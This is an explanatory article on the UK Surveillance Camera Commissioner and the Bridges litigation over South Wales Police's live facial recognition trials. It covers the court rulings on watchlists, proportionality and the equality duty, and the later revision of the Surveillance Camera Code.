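# The UK Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Bridges facial recognition case

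## The commissioner, the code and the South Wales trial, 2012–2018

Parliament created the office of Surveillance Camera Commissioner in 2012. The commissioner encourages the police and local councils in England and Wales to follow the Surveillance Camera Code, the Home Secretary's code of practice on CCTV and similar systems in public places. Since 2021 the commissioner has also served as Biometrics Commissioner.

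In the leading English case on live facial recognition, Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over its use of the software. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera in real time with a watchlist, the set of facial images that the police choose for a deployment. The judges called the technology "automated facial recognition", or AFR. The commissioner joined the case as an intervener, which is a non-party that the court allows to make submissions. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because neither the code nor the commissioner's guidance settled whom the police could look for, or where.

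### The 2012 Act and the code

The commissioner's office came out of a political promise. Panopticon's *New CCTV Code of Practice*, a post on a barristers' blog, presented the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* as the Coalition government's commitment to restrain state surveillance of ordinary citizens. The Home Office's *Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (2013) similarly cited public concern that the state might abuse cameras in public places. Ministers wanted people to feel protected by cameras, not spied on. They called this "surveillance by consent", by analogy with the British idea that the police work with the public's general support.

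Section 29 of the Act requires the Home Secretary to write the code after consulting the police, the commissioner and others. The section defines surveillance camera systems broadly enough to include any system for "processing or checking" images, and everyone in the Bridges case agreed that this covers live facial recognition. The code may also cover whether to use cameras and where to put them. Under section 30, both Houses of Parliament must approve the code before it takes effect, and under section 31 the Home Secretary must keep it under review.

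The code's legal force comes from section 33 of the Act. Chief constables, councils and certain other public authorities must "have regard to" the code, so they must take it into account but need not follow it in every case. Breaking the code is not in itself a crime or a ground for a civil claim, but a court may consider an authority's failure to have regard to it when deciding other questions.

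Section 34 gives the commissioner three functions: to encourage compliance with the code, review how it works, and advise on it, including on changes and breaches. The commissioner also reports every year to the Home Secretary, who must put the report before Parliament. The commissioner has no power to inspect or punish, according to the office's *About us* page. Tony Porter, who was commissioner during the South Wales trial, said in *A farewell looking back to the future through the camera lens* (2020), "My powers are simply to advise."

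The Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection law, does have enforcement powers. Much CCTV footage is also personal data, so the two offices overlapped from the start. *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, a review of British surveillance, found that the boundary between them was often hard to draw. In its 2013 response to the consultation on the draft code, the Home Office noted that some respondents had warned that the code might have limited effect because the new commissioner could encourage and advise but not inspect or enforce. Ministers replied that they meant to regulate in steps over three to five years.

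### What the code and the guidance said about faces

The Home Office wrote the 2013 code mainly for ordinary CCTV and number plate cameras, with a few paragraphs on facial recognition. Any use of facial recognition had to be "clearly justified and proportionate" and suitably validated, and a human had to intervene before any decision that harmed the person identified. A footnote named the commissioner as a source of advice on validation. Operators also had to check regularly that the data behind the system was fit for purpose, and to have a "clear policy" on whose details went into the reference database. The code did not set out what that policy should contain, so a force could comply with this requirement and still include almost anyone, provided that it wrote its criteria down.

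The campaign group Big Brother Watch quoted a written answer from the policing minister, Nick Hurd, that "There is no legislation regulating the use of CCTV cameras with facial recognition". This was true in that no Act named the technology, but Porter's *Response to the Big Brother Watch report*, a statement of May 2018, pointed out that the code explicitly covered police use of it. Even so, Porter did not consider the existing or expected legislation "wholly sufficient". He thought the rules for overt surveillance were far less robust than those for covert surveillance, even though overt technology was becoming just as intrusive. He thought the police were doing their best within that framework, and that the government was responsible for improving it.

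That month Porter also brought representatives of South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police together with Liberty, Privacy International and Big Brother Watch at a meeting of his advisory council, according to the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Facing Up To Face Identification Systems (AFR)* (2018).

In October 2018 Porter issued guidance for police forces, which he republished unchanged in March 2019 as *Police use of automated facial recognition technology with surveillance camera systems* (2019). It dealt mainly with how a force should judge whether a deployment was necessary and proportionate. It also covered risk assessments, recommended the commissioner's self-assessment tool and suggested what kind of images to use in watchlists. Porter described parts of it as his own reading of the Act and the code in the absence of case law. Chief constables had to have regard to the code,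 but not to this guidance. South Wales Police had already been using the software for more than a year when the guidance appeared.

### How live facial recognition works

The Court of Appeal described the process in six steps:

1. The police compile a watchlist from facial images, and the software turns the features of each face into numerical values.
2. A CCTV camera films people as they pass.
3. The software detects the faces in the footage and isolates each one.
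4. It extracts the features of each isolated face and produces a biometric template, which is a set of measurements unique to that image.
5. It compares the template with those of the faces on the watchlist.
6. It gives each comparison a similarity score. The higher the score, the more likely it is that the two images show the same person. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the software reports a match.

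The threshold matters because two photographs of one person never look quite the same, and two strangers may look alike. Lowering the threshold helps the software find more of the people on the watchlist, but it also produces more false alerts, in which the software matches two different people. Raising it has the opposite effect. An officer who checks each match can discard the false alerts but will not see the matches that the software missed.

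Manufacturers generally suggest a setting, and most systems let the user change it. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), the High Court gave the usual targets as false alarm rates of 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. If these are rates per face scanned, scanning 100,000 faces would produce about 100, 10 or 1 false alerts, respectively.

### The South Wales trial

South Wales Police led the national trials of facial recognition, with grants from the Home Office. It used NeoFace Watch, a program developed by the Japanese company NEC, and called its live system "AFR Locate". Between May 2017 and April 2019 it deployed the system about 50 times, first at the Champions League final in Cardiff and later at events including rugby internationals, pop concerts and an Elvis Presley festival. The first deployment led to the arrest of a man wanted for domestic violence.

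Officers mounted cameras on vans, poles or posts. The software could detect up to five faces in a frame and capture ten frames a second, so it could scan up to 50 faces a second, though many of these would be repeat images of the same people. The force generally chose locations where it could scan as many people as possible. It scanned about 21,500 faces at one rugby match in November 2017 and about 44,500 over a weekend event in Swansea. The courts put the total at around 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people the police did not suspect of anything.

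Watchlists held between 400 and 800 people, with a technical maximum of 2,000 images. Most images were custody photographs. The lists included people wanted on warrants, escaped prisoners, suspects, missing or vulnerable people, and people "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. The force set no minimum seriousness for the offence. The High Court noted that the force also did not need any particular reason to think that a suspect would be near the camera.

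When the software reported a match, a police officer compared the two images. If the officer thought they showed different people, nothing further happened. Otherwise the officer could alert colleagues nearby, who made their own judgement before approaching anyone. If a face did not match, the system immediately and automatically deleted its image and template, and no officer saw either. It deleted images of matched faces within 24 hours. The police kept match reports and the ordinary CCTV recording for 31 days.

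The force announced deployments on social media, put up signs and handed out cards. It did not always publicise the details beforehand. An inspector explained that a wanted person might stay away if it did. Both courts thought it reasonable to suppose that, even with the signs, many people did not know the software was scanning them.

### Queen Street and the false alerts

On 21 December 2017, the force parked a marked van on Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, and ran the system from 8 am to 4 pm. It used three watchlists. The first contained one person suspected of a serious crime, the second 382 people wanted on warrants, and the third 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The software reported ten possible matches, of which eight were correct and led to two arrests. Officers did not intervene in one of the two false matches.

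Whether two false alerts out of ten is a good result depends on the denominator. The force's operating procedures, published in November 2018, set a ceiling of one false alert in 1,000. The force did not specify what the 1,000 referred to, but the natural reading is faces scanned. The trial scanned 500,000 faces over 50 deployments, an average of 10,000 each, so on that reading an average deployment could produce ten false alerts and stay within the ceiling.

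At Queen Street one alert in five was wrong. If the cameras scanned an average 10,000 faces that day (the force did not routinely count them), the same two errors amount to one in 5,000 faces, well inside the limit. The rate per face measures the risk to someone walking past, which is low, while the share of alerts that are wrong shows how far an officer can trust an alert. That share can be high even with very accurate software, because hardly anyone in a shopping street is on a watchlist, so a tiny error rate over thousands of strangers can easily produce as many alerts as the few wanted people who pass.

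The share of false alerts was much higher over a longer period than at Queen Street. Dominic Edgell, a police constable, reviewed the deployments after the Champions League final up to June 2018 and counted 290 alerts. Of these, 82 were correct and 208 (about 72%) were false.

### The defence exhibition

The second deployment took place on 27 March 2018 at the Motorpoint Arena in Cardiff, which was hosting a defence trade exhibition. In earlier years protesters had caused damage at the event, and there had been two hoax bomb calls. The force pointed its cameras at the entrance from 8.30 am to 4 pm. The first watchlist covered six people arrested at the previous year's event, five of whom had convictions. The second had 347 people wanted on warrants, and the third had 161 suspects, whose alleged offences ranged from minor to very serious.

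There were no false alerts and no arrests. The software correctly picked out one of the six, a woman with a suspended prison sentence for a false bomb report at the previous year's exhibition. Officers told the event commander that she was there and took no further action.

Bridges says he was present on both days. On Queen Street, he says, he was six to ten feet from the van and saw no sign or other warning before he came close to it. At the arena he was protesting, mostly 25 to 30 metres from the van but at one point nearer, and did not know about the cameras until he saw the van. He was not on any watchlist. The force could not check whether it had scanned his face, because it had deleted the footage and the system kept no record of people who did not match. The force accepted his account for practical reasons, so that the courts could decide the legal questions.

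### The law behind the claim

With the support of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, Bridges filed a claim on 3 October 2018. It rested on three bodies of law.

One was the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires a public authority to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty concerns how an authority reaches a decision, so an authority can breach it by failing to ask whether a policy might affect women or ethnic minorities differently, even if nobody proves that it does.

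Section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights. In this written assessment, the organisation describes what it intends to do, assesses the risks and sets out how it will deal with them.

The broadest part of the claim relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A public authority may interfere with this right to prevent crime, among other purposes, but only if the interference is necessary in a democratic society and "in accordance with the law". The second condition requires more than a general police power to act. Published rules must let people foresee the consequences for them and must limit officials' discretion. These rules may be in a code of practice or a force's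 own published policy rather than an Act of Parliament, provided that they operate within a framework of law and can be enforced effectively.

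## The case in the courts, 2018–2020

Two courts heard the claim and disagreed on the main question of whether the rules on live facial recognition were precise enough to count as law. On 4 September 2019, after a three-day hearing in Cardiff, the High Court dismissed the claim on every ground. Less than a year later, the Court of Appeal allowed Bridges's appeal on three of five grounds. The lawyers believed that no court anywhere had considered the technology before. All sides wanted guidance before police forces adopted it nationally, and they agreed not to seek costs from one another.

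### The High Court's judgment

Lord Justice Haddon-Cave and Mr Justice Swift accepted much of Bridges's argument. They held that Article 8 applies as soon as the police capture a biometric template, even if they delete it a moment later, because the template identifies one person precisely, as a fingerprint does (paragraphs 57–59). They rejected South Wales Police's argument that people in a public street must expect cameras, and that software which discards a face almost at once hardly affects their private life. They also held that the force was processing the personal data of everyone who passed the camera, not only people on the watchlist.

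Bridges lost because the judges thought the force could justify the interference. In their view it needed no new statutory power. The police need one to take fingerprints, which would otherwise be an assault, but the common law already lets them gather information without force or trespass in order to prevent crime. By the time of the appeal Bridges accepted this. The High Court then found "a clear and sufficient legal framework" with three layers (paragraph 84):

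- the Data Protection Act 2018, under which the police may process biometric data only if this is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement;
- the Surveillance Camera Code;
- the force's own policies, namely its operating procedures, the reports that officers wrote for each deployment and a policy on sensitive data.

The judges held that Parliament did not have to specify which offences could put someone on a watchlist, or how the police should set the software, because general data protection principles were enough to prevent arbitrary use (paragraph 96). They added that the law would need periodic review as the technology developed.

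They also found both deployments proportionate. They noted that over the whole trial, the software had led to arrests or other outcomes in 37 cases where the police had failed to find the person by existing methods (paragraph 106).

### What the two commissioners argued

Porter, as Surveillance Camera Commissioner, made only written submissions to the High Court. He described the code as a "full system approach" to regulating surveillance cameras, because it set out the standard the government expected and pointed to the other laws that applied. The judges agreed (paragraph 91). This helped the police, although Porter had publicly doubted whether the legislation was sufficient, and Bridges's lawyers cited his doubts. The two views are compatible, because a code may cover every aspect of running a camera system and still rest on weak legislation. But the judges relied on the code in finding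 that the law as a whole was adequate.

Porter's guidance helped Bridges on a different point. It compared the potential intrusion from facial recognition with that from some covert surveillance, and the judges cited it when they held that Article 8 applied (paragraph 61 of their judgment).

On appeal, Porter's barrister, Andrew Sharland, argued more narrowly that the case concerned local deployment by one force, not a possible national system, and that local policies can count as law under Article 8. He relied on *Munjaz v United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted a high-security hospital's own policy on secluding patients as clear enough. The Court of Appeal agreed with him (paragraph 61). This did not help the force, because the judges found its local policies too vague, but it meant that better policies might fix the problem.

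Porter also asked the court to admit a letter that he and others had sent to the Home Secretary on 4 December 2019. Porter and the Home Secretary disagreed about the role of a Home Office advisory board on police facial recognition, where Porter's office had a seat. The Home Secretary objected to the letter, and the judges refused to admit it because the board had played no part in the High Court's reasoning (paragraphs 206–208).

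The Information Commissioner supported Bridges on the main question, telling the High Court that the law should specify which categories of people could go on a watchlist and for what purposes the police could use the software. She also wanted someone independent to authorise each use and each decision to put a person on a list. Unlike Bridges, she did not propose limiting watchlists to "serious criminals at large".

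On appeal she relied on an EU ruling, *Tele2 and Watson*, which set strict conditions for laws requiring telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications. One condition was prior review by a court or an independent body. The Court of Appeal thought the ruling was of little help, because it dealt mainly with proportionality, applied specific EU rules and concerned covert surveillance (paragraph 64). The judges still came closer to her view of the law than to Porter's description of the code. They agreed that the rules on watchlists were inadequate, but did not require independent authorisation.

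### Ground 1: the who and where questions

Three senior judges, Sir Terence Etherton, Dame Victoria Sharp and Lord Justice Singh, heard the appeal by video link in June 2020. They ruled unanimously on 11 August.

The Court of Appeal found the High Court's remarks about future review "a little curious" (paragraph 58). It reasoned that an interference with private life either is in accordance with the law or is not, and that it made no difference that the force was running a trial. How precise the law must be depends on how intrusive the police action is. To judge intrusiveness, the court placed facial recognition on a spectrum between two earlier cases (paragraph 85).

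*Catt*, at the less intrusive end, concerned a peace campaigner whose presence at protests the police had recorded on an "extremism database". The information was about his public activities, and the police had not used intrusive techniques to get it. The UK Supreme Court held that general data protection law, together with a police code and guidance, was sufficient. South Wales Police and the Home Secretary based their argument on this decision.

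*S v United Kingdom* was at the other end. The police in that case had kept the fingerprints and DNA of people who had never been convicted, and could do so indefinitely, whatever the alleged offence. Bridges's lawyers relied on the case, but the judges pointed out that the European Court had based its decision on whether keeping the data was necessary and had left open whether the rules were precise enough (paragraph 65).

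The Court of Appeal placed live facial recognition somewhere in the middle and rejected the force's comparison with ordinary photographs and CCTV. The technology was new and automated, it processed the faces of large numbers of people in whom the police had no interest, and data protection law classed the resulting data as sensitive (paragraphs 86–89). It therefore needed more than the rules that had been adequate for written notes about a protester.

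The judges found two gaps, which they called the "who question" and the "where question". It was not clear whom the police could put on a watchlist, or whether there were any criteria for where they could use the cameras. On both points, "too much discretion is currently left to individual police officers" (paragraph 91). The judges looked for answers to both questions in each layer of the rules.

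The Data Protection Act was an important safeguard, but in substance it required only that the police have a proper law enforcement purpose and that using the technology be necessary for it (paragraph 92). The Surveillance Camera Code required a "clear policy" on watchlists but did not specify its content. The judges said the code could have set requirements for who was included and for where the technology could be used (paragraph 118). The commissioner's own guidance did not tell forces what their policies should say on either point. The judges called these gaps "the two critical defects" in the framework (paragraph 120).

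This left the force's own documents. Its privacy impact assessment listed people suspected of an offence, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three categories as objective, but found that the last could cover anyone who interested the police (paragraph 124). A later assessment omitted that category, so the documents were inconsistent. Under the operating procedures, officers were to consider the size of the watchlist, the quality and source of the images and the "rationale for inclusion", but the procedures did not define who was eligible.

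The force's barrister could point to little about where the system could be used beyond a statement that the force had used it at "all event types", from concerts and sports events to indoor arenas. This description of past use did not limit where the force could use the system. No document required, for example, reasonable grounds to think that someone on the watchlist would be there (paragraph 130). The judges thought that adequate rules on who could be put on a watchlist might often settle where the system could be used, since the police would go where they expected to find those people (paragraph 96).

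Bridges's lawyers, Dan Squires, Aidan Wills and Megan Goulding, argued in the *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (2020) that a member of a peaceful protest movement could not tell whether the police were allowed to put them on a watchlist to gather intelligence, or whether they had already done so. The ruling deals with only the first question. Clear criteria would tell the protester who could be put on a watchlist, but the judges accepted that the police could still refuse to confirm or deny whether a particular person was on one (paragraph 95).

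Squires asked the judges to imagine the country's CCTV cameras connected to the software, so that the police could follow a person from place to place. The judges declined to consider hypothetical uses and said that they would examine only the interference in this case (paragraph 60). But they objected to the intelligence category because of the people it could cover, whether or not the force had ever listed them, so in practice they judged the rules partly by what the rules allowed.

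The system already deleted non-matching faces almost immediately. The judges considered this safeguard crucial and wanted the rules to require it, not merely describe it (paragraph 93).

### Ground 2: proportionality

The Court of Appeal had already decided that the force acted without adequate rules, so it did not need to ask whether the two deployments were also disproportionate. It considered the question anyway because it had heard full argument on it, and ruled against Bridges on this point (paragraphs 131–144).

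Bridges's lawyers argued that the High Court had weighed the benefits of each deployment against the effect on Bridges alone, when it should have considered everyone whose face the cameras scanned. The Court of Appeal replied that Bridges had complained about the use of the technology against himself on two particular occasions. It said that it might well be right to consider everyone affected if someone challenged a general policy or a piece of legislation (paragraph 140). In any case, the court said, the effect on each of the other people was as negligible as the effect on him, and it did not become weightier because many people experienced it, as this was "not a question of simple multiplication" (paragraph 143).

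The *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument*, written four months earlier, contains the best case against this reasoning. Using figures from 66 deployments between September 2017 and September 2019, the lawyers calculated an average of 2.35 correct alerts and 0.88 arrests per deployment, mostly for relatively minor offences. Where the force had counted faces, it had scanned about 12,000 each time, or roughly 13,600 for every arrest. The lawyers argued that if it is proportionate to scan 10,000 people to make one minor arrest, it must be proportionate to scan a million to make 100. The police could then use the software in many public places, perhaps permanently.

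The judges' approach has a weakness. Larger deployments bring greater benefits, because scanning more people leads to more arrests. But if judges always measure the harm by the effect on one passer-by, it stays the same however many people the police scan, so a larger operation will always seem more proportionate than a smaller one.

But the example does not show that the two Cardiff deployments were disproportionate. The ratio of faces to arrests is the same for 10,000 people as for a million, so adding up the harm gives no reason to accept the small operation and reject the large one. Permanent scanning is more worrying because the same people would pass the cameras repeatedly, and the police might be able to follow their movements. The effect on each person would then no longer be negligible, and a court could take it into account without multiplying it by the number of people scanned.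 The judgment therefore gives the police more support for occasional deployments than for a permanent network.

### Grounds 3 and 4: the data protection documents

Ground 3 concerned the force's data protection impact assessment. Squires relied on his written argument, and the Information Commissioner's barrister argued the point at the hearing. He said the assessment barely considered the risks to the public from indiscriminate collection of their data.

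The Court of Appeal thought some of the criticism of the force's assessment unfair. The force had recognised that people might find the technology intrusive and that it would scan as many faces as possible. However, it had written the assessment assuming that its use of the software complied with Article 8. Since the judges had found that it did not, the "inevitable consequence" was that the force had failed to assess the risks properly or to plan measures against them (paragraph 153). Ground 3 therefore succeeded because ground 1 did.

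Ground 4 was about the policy document that the 2018 Act requires of an organisation that processes sensitive data. The High Court had doubted whether the force's policy was detailed enough, but had declined to decide. Bridges argued that the court had to decide, because without an adequate policy the processing was unlawful.

The Court of Appeal disagreed (paragraphs 158–162). Both Cardiff deployments took place before the 2018 Act came into force, so the policy mattered only for future use. When the High Court heard the case, the Information Commissioner had not yet published guidance on what such a policy should contain, and she thought the force's policy met the requirements, "if barely so". She issued a template in November 2019, and the force revised its policy to reflect it.

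### Ground 5: the equality duty

Bridges claimed that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never properly tried to find out whether its software was biased. He did not claim that the software was biased. The concern was indirect discrimination, where a practice applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage, for example if the software produced more false alerts for women or for people from ethnic minorities.

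The force had carried out an equality assessment in April 2017. According to the *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument*, the force concluded that the system could not affect groups differently because it did not define anyone's race or sex. The assessment covered whether the police would deliberately single out a group, but missed the possibility that the software might be worse at recognising some faces. The force never carried out another assessment.

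Both sides produced evidence about the software. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, explained that facial recognition software learns from training images and may make more mistakes with groups that are poorly represented in them. He said that common systems were biased, but he had no access to this system's training images and so could not say whether it was. Paul Roberts, who worked for the supplier, said that the images included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. The details were commercially sensitive, and the company would not release them.

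The High Court had found "an air of unreality" about the complaint, since nobody had shown that this particular software discriminated. The Court of Appeal said that this put the cart before the horse (paragraph 182). The public sector equality duty is meant to make public authorities look for information they might otherwise miss. They must take reasonable steps themselves and cannot delegate the task, so the supplier's assurances were not enough (paragraph 199).

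The force also relied on a review of alerts by one of its officers, Dominic Edgell. Of 188 alerts for men, 66% were false, compared with 82% of 102 alerts for women. Edgell attributed the difference mainly to two women on the watchlists whose features were so generic that they matched many other faces. About 98% of both the correct and the false alerts involved people he classed as "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias.

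He had figures only for people who triggered an alert. To know whether women faced a higher risk, he would also have needed the numbers of men and women who walked past. His figures amount to 124 false alerts for men and 84 for women. If the crowds were half female, women were about a third less likely than men to trigger a false alert. If only one person in three was a woman, women were about a third more likely. The force could not tell which was closer to the truth because it had deleted the data on everyone else. The judges accepted that this deletion protected the public, but said that the software still needed testing for bias (paragraph 191).

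The High Court had also been reassured that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal gave three reasons why this check did not satisfy the equality duty (paragraph 185). First, the duty concerns what an authority finds out and considers when it makes a policy, and the officer checked matches only after the policy was made. Second, people also make mistakes, especially when they identify strangers, which is why judges warn juries about identification evidence. Third, the check did not address the complaint that the force had not obtained information about possible bias.

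The judges said that the police were trialling the technology made it, if anything, more important to gather the information (paragraph 200). They traced the duty back to the 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. That inquiry had found institutional racism, and the judges said public concern about relations between the police and ethnic minorities had not diminished since.

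### What the court ordered

The Court of Appeal's *Order* (2020) contains three declarations, or formal statements of the legal position. They state that the force's use of the software on the two dates and "on an ongoing basis" was not in accordance with the law, that its impact assessment for the continuing use was therefore inadequate, and that it had not complied with the equality duty. Bridges had originally also asked for damages, but the parties agreed that a declaration was enough. They could not agree on its wording, and the judges chose the force's version as the more accurate (paragraph 210). The force did not seek to appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020).

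None of this banned live facial recognition. Bridges had not asked for a ban, and his lawyers accepted that the police could use the technology lawfully with proper constraints. The judges also did not find the software biased, and they noted in their summary that there was no clear evidence of bias.

The judges also did not require an Act of Parliament. Published local policies could be enough if they limited officers' discretion, and the judges said it was "not a matter for this Court" whether the rules should be national or local. They thought it might be prudent for forces' policies to be consistent, and suggested that the Home Secretary could achieve this by amending the Surveillance Camera Code (paragraph 118).

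## The revised code and the future of the office, 2020–2025

### Porter's response to the judgment

The Court of Appeal had suggested that the Home Secretary amend the Surveillance Camera Code, as Porter had been requesting since 2015. In his statement on the judgment, Porter welcomed the ruling and praised South Wales Police for its openness. He did not think the decision would end live facial recognition, which he wanted the police to be able to use. He blamed the Home Office, which he said had been "asleep on watch" while the police did their best with an outdated code.

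Porter described his efforts to get the code updated in a blog post published on the day of the judgment, *What next for automated facial recognition?* (Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2020). He had asked for an update in his 2015 review of the code and in every annual report since, and had offered to write it himself. The Home Office promised an update in June 2018 but had not produced one two years later. In the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's annual report for 2018–19, Porter asked for a code that remained "principle-based" but gave stronger guidance on how the police should authorise and use facial recognition. He did not want a separate code for every technology.

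Porter also opposed the government's plan to have one person serve as both Surveillance Camera Commissioner and Biometrics Commissioner, the official who oversees how the police keep DNA and fingerprints. The Home Office argued that facial recognition raised issues for both offices and that a joint appointment would simplify oversight. He replied that 95% of his work had nothing to do with facial recognition, and that the Biometrics Commissioner had no responsibility for faces. Both commissioners worked three days a week, so the joint post would be more than a full-time job. The only consultation he could recall was a 30-minute conversation with someone who knew little about his work. The Home Office went ahead, and Fraser Sampson took over both roles in March 2021.

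### "Facing the Camera"

Shortly before he left, Porter issued new guidance for police forces, *Facing the Camera*. It is dated November 2020 but was released on 3 December (Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2020). It could not change the code, which only the Home Secretary can amend.

Francesca Whitelaw, one of the barristers who represented South Wales Police in the appeal, summarised the guidance in 5 Essex's *Facing up to the Future* (2022). Besides the who and where questions, Porter expected a force's policy to explain what problem the force wanted to solve, why it needed facial recognition, when and for how long it would use the technology, and how it would manage the risks. The force had to show that a deployment was necessary, not merely convenient, and that no less intrusive method would work.

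Porter accepted that the police might sometimes need to put victims, witnesses and close associates of wanted people on watchlists. He wanted controls on listing people with characteristics that equality law protects, such as age or disability. After the judgment, he had promised to consider how his guidance could alert forces to possible bias in the software. In a talk that autumn, reported by Professional Security, he called for a national procurement strategy to help keep biased products out of policing. He also objected to officers authorising their own deployments, which he called "akin to marking your own homework".

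### How the Home Office revised the code

On 28 July 2021, the Home Office wrote to the organisations it had to consult and gave them until 8 September to reply. It published the draft on 13 August. According to the Home Office's *Surveillance Camera Code* summary of responses, officials had four aims: to update the references to legislation, to reflect the Bridges judgment "at a high level", to simplify the text, and to avoid any new burden on the police or councils. The last two aims left little room for detailed rules on watchlists.

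Six of those organisations replied. Sampson's office invited comments from anyone interested and received another 36 responses, nine of them from police and local authorities. Most respondents supported the changes.

The Home Office laid the revised code before Parliament on 16 November 2021. Both Houses had to approve the original code, but an amended one takes effect unless either House rejects it within 40 days. On 11 January 2022 an MP tabled an early day motion against it, which received one signature. The code came into force the next day.

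### The new passage on live facial recognition

Under paragraph 12.3 of the Home Office's *Amended Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (2021), chief constables who use live facial recognition to find people on a watchlist should:

- publish the categories of people they may put on a watchlist, and their criteria for when and where to use the software, bearing in mind that they may use it only for a lawful policing purpose;
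- ensure that the system deletes biometric data immediately or almost immediately if it produces no alert;
- have regard to the public sector equality duty, especially any adverse effect of the software on protected groups;
- set up a process for authorising deployments, with criteria for which officers may do so.

The consultation did not change this passage, as the Home Office's August draft had the same four requirements.

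The 2013 code required a "clear policy" on who could be included in the database. The new code requires forces to publish the categories of people they include, but it does not specify which categories are acceptable. A force could publish the category that the Court of Appeal had rejected, "other persons where intelligence is required", and still comply with the wording of paragraph 12.3. The judges had said that the code could set the requirements itself. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) cited that part of the judgment in its consultation response and called the new passage a "small addition".

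The rules on where police can use facial recognition have the same problem. Forces must now publish their criteria, which is an improvement, but they choose the criteria themselves. The code's only limit is that the police must have a lawful purpose, and the judges had found a similar limit in the Data Protection Act insufficient.

Some parliamentarians thought the code was stricter than it was. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee told peers in its *23rd Report of Session 2021–22* (2021) that the police could use facial recognition only where they had reasonable grounds to expect someone on a watchlist to be present, and not for "fishing expeditions". The code contains no such rule. The rule came from draft guidance by the College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales. The Home Office had described that guidance in its *Explanatory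 memorandum to the Surveillance Code of Practice*. Lord Rosser, a Labour spokesman, later quoted the committee's account in the Lords.

The requirement to delete data answers the judges' concern in full, because the code now directs every force in England and Wales to do what South Wales Police already did.

The reference to the equality duty adds less, because the duty already applied to the police. Under the code, operators should also satisfy themselves that a system does not produce "unacceptable bias", but the code includes no method of testing for bias and no threshold for when it becomes unacceptable.

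The Court of Appeal had not required an authorisation process. The new process goes some way towards what Porter wanted, but each force still chooses who authorises its deployments, and that person need not be independent.

A force may still depart from any of the four requirements if it gives clear reasons. The Home Office told Parliament that the revision "does not change how police and local authorities can use surveillance camera systems". Officials left the detail to the College of Policing and to forces' own policies.

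### What the Home Office removed

The Home Office said that it had shortened the code without affecting its substance. The cuts included the phrase "surveillance by consent" and the footnote that had named the commissioner as a source of advice on validating facial recognition systems. The revised code still encourages authorities to consult the commissioner and other regulators before they try out new technology in public.

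The final code also omitted two other passages from the August draft, neither of them specifically about facial recognition. One gave toilets and changing rooms as examples of places where people have a particularly high expectation of privacy. The other explained when private operators, such as shopping centres, might use cameras covertly.

### Objections to the code

The BBC's *New police CCTV use rules criticised as bare bones* reported criticism of the draft code soon after it appeared. In *Facial recognition technology*, Porter, by then chief privacy officer at the facial recognition company Corsight AI, argued for more guidance and proposed that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees covert surveillance, should regulate the technology.

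His successor had tried to broaden the revision. In *Response to the Government's Statutory Consultation on the Surveillance Camera Code*, Sampson (2021) explained that the Home Office had ruled out any change to the code's structure, its principles or the list of bodies that had to have regard to it. He called the revision's scope "very modest". He wanted ministers to review that list and, at a minimum, to adopt the code voluntarily across government. He also wanted guidance on buying cameras from companies linked to human rights abuses. He did not oppose live facial recognition, and thought it "unhelpful" to single out the technology and "irrational" to demonise it.

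Liberty (2022), which had supported Bridges's claim, urged Parliament to reject the code and ban facial recognition. It complained that the code made only "four passing references" to the technology. The code does mention it in four places, although paragraph 12.3 is more than a passing reference. Liberty's broader objection was that neither House had properly examined the technology. It considered facial recognition a threat to privacy and protest and did not think anyone could ever remove its bias, so better watchlist rules would not have satisfied it.

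Peers debated the code on 2 February 2022, three weeks after it came into force, as recorded in Hansard's *Motion to Regret* (2022). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had tabled the motion, which expressed regret about the code but could not stop it. Lord Anderson, a former reviewer of surveillance law, compared the code unfavourably with the detailed codes on covert surveillance. He quoted Sampson's complaint that officials had refused to add "even a sentence" on ethics because it would be too burdensome. Baroness Falkner chaired the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the public sector equality duty. She said the government had not consulted the commission, even though the police had lost the Bridges case partly because of that duty.

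Baroness Williams replied for the government that a code based on principles went out of date more slowly than one about particular technologies, and that the College of Policing would provide the detail. The summary of consultation responses had similarly stated that making more bodies follow the code would add burdens and require separate legislation, and that banning any technology would conflict with the government's commitment to let the police use new tools.

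Williams also told peers that the Court of Appeal had found the legislative framework sufficient. This was only partly right, because the judges had also found two critical defects in the framework as a whole. Clement-Jones withdrew his motion without a vote.

### The College of Policing's guidance

The College of Policing published its guidance on 22 March 2022. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022) suggests that forces may put the following people on a watchlist:

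- people whom the courts are seeking;
- suspects, including anyone the police reasonably suspect is committing a crime or about to commit one;
- people who would break their bail conditions, a court order or another restriction by being at the location;
- missing people at increased risk of harm;
- people who pose a risk to themselves or others;
- victims of crime, people who probably have important information for an investigation, or close associates of someone who is wanted or poses a risk.

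The Home Office's memorandum to Parliament had mentioned only the first three categories. The last category caused the most controversy. *Police guidance on facial recognition technology ‘a hammer blow to privacy’* (Thompson, 2022) quoted Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, as saying that it "specifically allows innocent people to be put on facial recognition watchlists". David Tucker, the College's head of crime, replied that the police should use the technology only when less intrusive methods would not achieve the same results.

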